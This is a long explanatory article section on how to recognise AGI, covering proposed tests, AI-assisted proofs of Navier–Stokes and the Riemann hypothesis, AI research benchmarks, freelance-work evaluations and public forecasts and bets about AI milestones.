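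The AGI Society, which runs a long-standing AGI research conference, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Its evidence on the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, comes from earlier GPT models, not Astra. For Astra, it quotes OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

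The Society's list includes physical tests. In the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and make coffee. Marcus has suggested a harder version, in which the machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The Society reports evaluations of Astra in areas ranging from browsing and programming to science and professional work, none of which requires a body.

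Whether that matters depends on the checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight, so a system with perfect marks for thought and none for movement would get 50%. People who are completely paralysed keep all of their general intelligence, which is a good reason to side with Hendrycks and colleagues. But the coffee test also involves knowing where strangers keep their mugs, noticing that the jug is cracked and recovering from a spill. Testers could separate these demands from motor skill by giving the AI a camera and letting it direct a person who does exactly as told. Morris and colleagues think failing a task like Marcus's may show that a system isn't an AGI, but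 passing it would hardly be enough to show that it is one.

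## Evidence from AI at work: discovery, AI research and jobs

Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist of ten abilities does not include original discovery, yet many people would refuse to call a system AGI until it had made an important discovery. Open problems are in one way an ideal test, since training data can't contain an answer that doesn't exist yet. But people usually choose the problem, suggest approaches and throw out failures, so it can be hard to tell how much of the work the machine did. The same difficulty arises when AI systems help to design their successors or take on paid jobs.

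### Knowing so much and connecting so little

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, why language models had not made a single discovery by connecting facts they had memorised. The models had memorised a large part of what people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice connections, for instance that a treatment for one condition ought to help with another that has the same cause.

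People do make discoveries like that. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Using only these published findings, he suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.

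Patel's question is harder to answer than Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing, because a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. If a model has read both sets of papers and still misses the link between them, it must lack something else. It might lack an ability, or it might not have had the chance to look for such links. In 2023 people mostly used models to answer one question at a time, and nobody had left a model to search the medical literature for months.

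Demis Hassabis has suggested a test of whether a model can go beyond its training data. Researchers would train it only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could check the model's answer against the known theory, which in principle would not be in the training data.

A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, so the model might fail because it was poorly trained overall. The testers would also have to decide how much to tell it. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and his friend Marcel Grossmann later pointed him to the geometry he needed. A prompt that mentioned both would reveal much of the discovery. And since no one else made the discovery before Einstein,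 failing can't show that a system is less capable than people in general.

A pass would be much more informative, provided no later physics had leaked into the training text through a reprint or a modern footnote. It is hard to think of a narrow system that could pass.

Without a rerun of 1911, the evidence has to come from discoveries that AI systems make today. A claimed discovery counts only if the result is new and important enough that people had tried to get it or would have wanted to. Someone also has to establish what the people involved contributed, and someone with no stake in the result should check it. Mathematics has supplied most of the cases, largely because mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory.

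### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some very hard and others that few people ever tried. In October 2025, OpenAI executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026), the model had found solutions already in the literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website tracks the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". An "open" listing on his site meant only that he knew of no solution.

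Finding a forgotten proof is useful, and it can be difficult if the author used different terms or was working on something else, but it is an achievement in searching. The episode also shows that an open problem is a cleaner test in theory than in practice, because a model may have been trained on an answer that the people who set the test never saw. Keeping the test secret can't prevent this kind of contamination.

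Two later cases look different. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from another part of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, he marked each paragraph of the paper as written by a person or by AI, and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on a question Erdős raised in 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had dismissed the earlier claim, verified the result.

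Schmitt's case is the most relevant to Patel's question because the model applied a method from one area to a problem in another. But the problem was modest, and sceptics could still say that machines would not solve the great ones.

### Navier–Stokes and the human share

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes made a milestone claim with no date limit when he said at the time that these were "totally inaccessible to computers", as Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports.

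On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Clay's rules allow four answers. Two would prove that the flow stays smooth without an outside force, and two would give an example of a breakdown, which may include a smooth outside force.

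The difficulty in the second task is keeping the force, *f*, smooth, as the rules require. Any incompressible flow that blows up will satisfy the equation if *f* is defined as whatever is left over after moving every other term to one side, but *f* will then normally blow up too. OpenAI's agents found a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up, in which the terms that become infinite cancel each other so precisely that *f* stays smooth.

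As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had spent several years building blowups from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. AI systems supplied the step that made it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

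OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what its staff did:

1. On 1 September they heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones.
2. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof of smoothness and some for a breakdown.
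3. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
4. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

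On this account, nobody at OpenAI contributed a mathematical idea, but staff judged which problem was promising and which partial results were worth sharing, as a good research supervisor would. The rumour also helped, because a researcher who hears that a problem has been solved knows it is worth the effort. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work in total. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

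The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used several companies' models on related equations and kept drafts in an OpenAI coding tool. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of it. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training. Outsiders can't verify either statement, so it remains uncertain exactly how much humans contributed.

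The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. That description seems right, but most human discoveries also depend on others' work, continuing someone else's strategy past the point where it stalled. If the result stands, it refutes Connes's claim, because he said the problems were inaccessible to computers, not just that computers would need help.

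### A proof that nobody has read

Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the places where it equals zero determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a simple estimate. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. He conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

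Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. No one could read it all, but people became confident in the proof within a day because four separate questions had good answers.

- *Is it a proof of the right statement?* A correct proof of something subtly easier would be worthless. But the statement is only a few lines long, and other people had written it beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.
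- *Does it assume anything extra?* Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- *Could the checking software be wrong?* Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
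- *Could the files have tampered with the check?* The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original.

On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length, and also found it correct.

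Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, made the claim in the same week that Anthropic floated on the stock market. This is a serious reason to doubt anything that depends on his word. Nobody has to take his word that the proof is correct, but readers mostly have to trust him on how much of the work humans did, because the account of who did what is his own.

He says that over about six weeks he steered towards a promising approach while Claude worked out more and more of the argument, and that near the end it "far outpaced" him. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with at least one specific choice, the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, and admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. That admission makes it hard to believe that he supplied the decisive steps himself. But he is a number theorist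 with months of practice working with Claude, and nobody has shown that the model would have found the argument without him.

An earlier result shows more clearly what Claude did by itself. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had produced a smaller new result about the zeros as a by-product. Sutherland told Scientific American that this was evidence that AI can do interesting research, beyond solving specific problems that people give it.

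Other claims from the same autumn have had less scrutiny. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. One claimed result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and states that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1.

| Claim | Announced | Checks by others | Position at the latest report |
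|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean version available; Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" | Clay's review unfinished; researchers less confident than about Riemann (2 December) |
| Quasi-Riemann and OpenAI's other manuscripts | 6 October | Mathematicians are studying quasi-Riemann | Varies; OpenAI says results without a Lean proof could contain errors |
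| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Several checkers and teams | Certified in Lean; Clay undecided about the prize (2 December) |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions (the same proof) | 20 November | Sutherland's checks cover it | Passed those checks; still wider versions remain unproved |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without any force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | None possible, because a file of numerical data is missing | Unchecked (22 November) |

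The comparison of confidence in the first row comes from a BBC report that Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* summarises. It attributes the scepticism partly to the dispute over how much OpenAI relied on earlier work. That dispute is a reason to doubt how much credit OpenAI deserves, not whether the proof is correct. Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before a prize is awarded, so the lack of a prize is not yet evidence either way about whether a result is right. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

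### Are the ideas new?

Mathematicians want a proof to show why a statement is true, not just that it is. They also value developing new concepts that help with other problems, which they call theory building. Many had assumed that only a new theory would prove the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, describes knowing that the proof is correct without knowing what it is. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a very large assembly of existing techniques.

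OpenAI's proof of quasi-Riemann came with a 199-page explanation, so mathematicians have made more progress with it. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in it that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof uses completely different ingredients.

Keating's description of quasi-Riemann is close to what Patel had asked for. A model connected pieces that were in the literature and that people had already read. This is a lesser kind of originality than inventing general relativity, but Patel's complaint was that models couldn't do even this. Whatever stopped them in 2023 was not a permanent feature of systems that begin by learning to predict text.

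So the demand for theory building is a new and harder requirement. Mathematicians have long distinguished proving a conjecture from seeing which conjecture is worth making, and the old demand that a machine "originate" something can be read in the same way, so critics didn't invent the distinction after the fact. But hardly anyone builds theories or makes Nobel-worthy discoveries, so both are poor candidates for a necessary milestone.

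The proofs are also relevant to forecasting breakthroughs. Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody knows how to predict, because it needs an insight. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof came three months later, perhaps by other methods, so even the company that made the model had not predicted it.

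It is less clear how far success in mathematics carries over to other subjects. A system can try thousands of steps in Lean and find out at once which are valid, whereas a biologist may have to grow cells for a month to test a hypothesis. The ability to generate promising ideas should help in both fields, but a system can succeed with a lower proportion of good ideas when checking is quick and easy.

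Understanding a proof can also take longer than producing it. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, most of the work remained when the proof passed its checks.

### AI systems that do AI research

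If AI systems did AI research well enough, that alone could bring AGI closer, because they could begin recursive self-improvement, with each generation improving the next. This matters for missing-capability arguments because sceptics often say the missing idea has to come from people.

AI research is partly like mathematics, because a researcher can run an experiment and measure whether a model got better. But experiments take time and money, so a good researcher needs to choose them well. Researchers call this skill taste. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, is meant to measure it. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), it consists of eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data and fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). The comparison group was 24 human experts from companies including OpenAI,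 Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft, with at least two on each task.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. P-Zero also found that the models' score for experimental taste had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by about sixteen in a year.

The price may be the more important finding. If a laboratory can buy thirty attempts by a model for the price of one by an expert, and can recognise the best of them, the model doesn't have to be better than the expert. However, the human baseline is weak, because on some tasks it may rest on two people, and two other experts might have done noticeably better or worse. TasteVal also covers only how well a system designs experiments and interprets the results. It leaves out the choice of problem, which many researchers would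 call the larger part of taste.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran an experiment that came closer to testing invention. Agents tried to re-create a training method they had not seen, and the best agent reportedly achieved about 35% of the real method's improvement. For example, if the real method raised a model's score from 40 to 60, the agent's version would raise it to about 47.

The 35% figure doesn't show how much of the idea the agent found. Training methods often have many settings, and adjusting them carefully can produce a moderate gain without any new idea. An agent might also find the right idea but implement it badly. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside what an engineer could gain by adjusting the old method and what good researchers who had not seen the new one could achieve in the same time. The comparison with researchers matters because few people would rediscover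 all of a rival's method from a description of what it does.

The two results are compatible. TasteVal gives a system a defined task and rewards it for completing the task efficiently, whereas re-creating a method requires it to think of something that was not in its training data. Models appear to outperform experts at the first and to fall well short at the second. A laboratory that wants to hand its research over to models needs them to do both.

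Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in his essay *AI Systems Are About To Start Building Themselves* that creativity was the key variable in how fast AI could improve itself. Early in 2026 he said that AI had not yet shown creativity in a major way. He changed his forecast after the results in mathematics and TasteVal. NDTV quotes his newsletter as saying that full recursive self-improvement now seemed more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas he had previously thought 2028 more likely.

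Clark used his milestone as a forecaster should. He named the ability, said it was absent, and moved his date when he saw evidence of it, without claiming that the question was fully settled. The one-year shift was also modest. But he works for the company whose models produced both the Riemann proof and the best TasteVal score, and he gave creativity in mathematics considerable weight as evidence about a field where answers take longer to check. TasteVal was not designed to measure creativity in the sense of choosing a new direction.

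Direct attempts at self-improvement have so far been small. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which tested training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters over four rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's scores improved modestly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea that AIs will generate better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. This is a good argument against a program that improves itself in isolation, but a weaker one against a laboratory where AI systems do the research while people keep buying chips and building data centres.

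### Freelance projects

Research is a tiny part of the economically valuable work that OpenAI's definition of AGI covers. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, measures how much ordinary freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person nearly 29 hours and cost more than $600.

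An agent receives the same written brief and client files as the freelancer did and has to hand in finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out jobs that need physical work or conversation with the client, so its selection of work favours AI agents.

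At launch, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Common failures included files that wouldn't open, missing parts and amateurish work. Agents were already scoring well on examinations and programming tests, so the index was useful evidence that those scores don't measure employability.

That figure describes the agents of October 2025, before any of the systems behind the great proofs of 2026, and it is a poor basis for a forecast. A project passes only if nearly everything in it is right. Suppose a typical project has thirty details that a client would insist on, and an agent gets each one right independently with the same probability:

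| Chance of getting each detail right | Chance that the whole project passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

An agent could therefore be quite competent at most parts of the work and still score close to the launch figure, and a moderate gain in reliability could raise its score steeply. The Tower of Hanoi shows much the same effect, though the numbers here are invented and real mistakes are not independent. The score also gives no credit in the many cases where an agent does half a job and a person finishes it, though many firms would use agents this way.

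Moravec's paradox partly explains how AI systems could prove theorems that had defeated everyone so soon after being unable to draw a presentable floor plan. Another reason is probably that proofs can be checked automatically. Lean can detect an error at step 4,000 of a proof, and the agent can keep trying. No program can detect that an animation looks clumsy or that the client wanted something warmer. If checking does make this difference, progress in paid work should come first in trades with objective tests, and great proofs are weak evidence about progress in other trades.

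### Whether anything changes at a threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI's effects on society, think it is a mistake to search for a decisive ability. In an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability marks a sudden change in how AI affects the world.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the war and world politics immediately. AGI would have neither property. Commentators could not agree whether o3 qualified as AGI, and a capable system has little economic effect until firms build products around it, train their staff, reorganise and satisfy the law. Those changes took decades with electricity and computers.

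Narayanan and Kapoor argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world, so looking for AGI in a laboratory is a category error. Their example is a medical researcher, whose work involves experiments on patients. If society doesn't let AI systems run such experiments by themselves, no AI system outperforms medical researchers, however capable it is. Definitions based on benchmarks fail for the opposite reason, since developers can reach the score without producing anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to work that machines have not yet taken over, which would keep changing what counts as "most economically valuable work".

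Their argument is persuasive about announcements. When Huang and Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, no employer could do anything that it couldn't have done the day before. The argument also explains why AI may be able to do a job many years before that job is automated, which forecasters tend to forget. But capabilities still matter. An AI medical researcher that society chooses not to employ is very different from one that nobody can build, and a sceptic who says "AGI is far off" generally means that nobody can build it yet.

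Mathematics provides some evidence against the claim that AI's effects arrive slowly. Mathematicians need no new factories or licences to use a proof, and within three months of September 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of long-standing problems and left people in the field wondering what their role would be. Yet the slower part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account also applies, because people have to read, simplify and teach the results, which will take months or years.

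The more serious reply is that automated AI research might be a threshold even if AGI is not. Adoption takes decades when millions of firms have to change, but only a handful of laboratories build leading models. These laboratories already use their own models and need nobody's permission to use the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can speed up without limit, citing limited computing power, the need to gather data from the world, and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas. They concede that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement might then bring discontinuities, and that building early warning systems for it would be wise.

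Simple arithmetic shows why the two sides can look at the same facts and disagree. Suppose AI systems do part of the research a hundred times faster than people, and the rest, a share *b* of the original time, goes no faster than before. Then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ 100)

| Share of the work that doesn't speed up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 times |
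| 10% | about 9 times |
| 1% | about 50 times |
| None | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work barely doubles the pace. Nearly all the acceleration comes from removing the last slow steps. If those steps are human judgements, such as which problem to pursue, a system that learned to make them well could speed up research quite abruptly. The milestone to watch would then be the choice of problem, which TasteVal omits. If the slow steps are training runs that occupy a data centre for weeks, more capable systems won't remove them directly but might find ways to need fewer.

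Even a steep rise need not have a recognisable starting point. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, made this point to Live Science about a proposed five-level scale of self-improvement, which runs from largely human-led development to systems that improve the way they improve themselves. As she reads it, responsibility would pass to the machines gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

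## Forecasts, bets and surveys that named a milestone

Most people who name a milestone give neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can later judge how wrong they were. A few have named a feat, a deadline and sometimes a probability in advance, and some of those deadlines have passed. Jack Clark, for example, set a date for the milestone he cared about and publicly revised the date when the evidence changed.

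### The least impressive feat

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, describes a conference panel at which most of the eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the "least impressive accomplishment" they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, on which the best score was then between 50% and 60%, and said no technique would raise it to 80% or 90% within two years.

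The question is hard because it asks for the *least* impressive feat, so a forecaster needs an idea of where the field's limits will be in two years. Safely predicting that no machine will win a Nobel Prize by next year doesn't require that. Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no such idea, and that people who can't say what will still be impossible in two years shouldn't be sure what will be impossible in ten.

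That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone may have good reason to think that a hundred problems remain before AGI without knowing which ten will be solved first. But they should be able to explain how they counted the problems, and Yudkowsky heard no such explanation.

Both panellists appear to have been right. A few months after the panel, a system scored up to 70% on Winograd schemas, and Yudkowsky guessed that the forecaster might be getting nervous with a year to go. But that was still short of 80%, and scores did not pass 90% until late 2019, about a year after the two-year deadline, so a three-year forecast would have been wrong.

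The essay also recalls that in 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and that in 1939, three years before he produced a uranium chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that one was impossible. These stories show that even leading experts can fail to see that a breakthrough is near. People retell them because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts make this mistake.

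### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how abruptly AI would progress, and looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI able to win gold under contest conditions would be built before one of the olympiads of 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

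Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their reputations instead of money. One standard scoring rule penalizes a forecaster by log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, Yudkowsky would beat Christiano by log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would beat Yudkowsky by log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, included the question in a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). A reader of Christiano's post also opened a market on Manifold, where people bet play money.

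| Forecaster, 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Penalty after gold |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Manifold market, soon after opening | 40% | 1.3 bits |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The forecasters with the best general records had been the least accurate about this milestone. The play-money market had been the most accurate, though only a handful of people had traded on it when it stood at 40%.

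The two men still had to settle what they had bet on. Yudkowsky had at first thought of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition that required the AI to be open-source before the contest began. He disliked that condition and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano wanted to count only systems built before the olympiad. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that the two deadlines were the largest source of confusion. The result came in July, so the difference hardly mattered. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed.

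He did better on a harder question. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those olympiads, which he defined as problem 6 unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024 Google's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it. In 2025 neither company's models solved problem 6. The event he had called least likely therefore didn't happen, though a slightly different rule would have made his forecast a near miss at best.

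Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters have said in advance how a result would change their estimates. After the result, Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medal was poor evidence of progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that some results would generate excitement without showing anything new.

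Both views can be reasonable. By July 2025 a gold medal was a small step from what people already knew, but it was a large surprise compared with what they expected in 2022. Christiano should have made most of his adjustment gradually as the models improved, well before the gold medal.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* also claimed that once machines could beat people at mathematics, little that was fundamental would remain. The author was right about the date and won the $500, but that did not support the claim about what would remain.

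### Five tasks for Musk and ten for Brundage

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with five things that AI would not be able to do in that year:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
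- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win $100,000 if AI could do at least three. Other people added to the stake, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the offer to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk never took the bet.

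In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks, since three separate systems would not be general. This is a sensible reading of the original offer, and he labelled it as a later clarification. But it makes the bet harder to win, and he added it after GPT-4 had made several of the tasks look easier.

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The judges may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. They may also allow some tailoring, but not ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking from the tasks because neither wanted the bet to depend on robots.

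Nobody has ruled on any of the tasks yet. The right-hand column gives an unofficial reading of where they stood in December 2026.

| Task | Standing |
|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausible, but needs a trial on new films |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably within reach |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Good prose is easy to get; accuracy every time is not |
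| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong results on ARC-AGI-3's small games; "almost any" covers far more |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible, because software can look up every citation |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length is no longer the obstacle; "bug-free" may be |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown; depends on the judges' taste |
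| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown; depends on the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Disputed; people steered the great proofs of 2026, and Nobel Prizes don't cover mathematics |
| Turn mathematical proofs into checkable code | Probably nearest to done |

The last task has become easier since the bet began. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the wording, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in the formal libraries, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. AI systems have since written very long proofs in Lean, but mostly of results they had helped to find, which is somewhat different from converting 20 papers by other people without a failure.

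For the programming task, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time on some software projects that take people years. At 90% reliability, it forecast a limit of projects that take people hours or days. Both forecasts are for projects whose results a program can easily check, and a non-expert's description seldom makes such a check possible.

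Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. He therefore needs AI to do at least one of those three, even if it does the other seven. If AI had an independent 95% chance of doing each of those seven, it would do them all only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. He nevertheless gave ten-to-one odds, staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense as a wager only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The stakes are weak evidence of what he believes, though, because both men promised to give their share to charity whoever wins.

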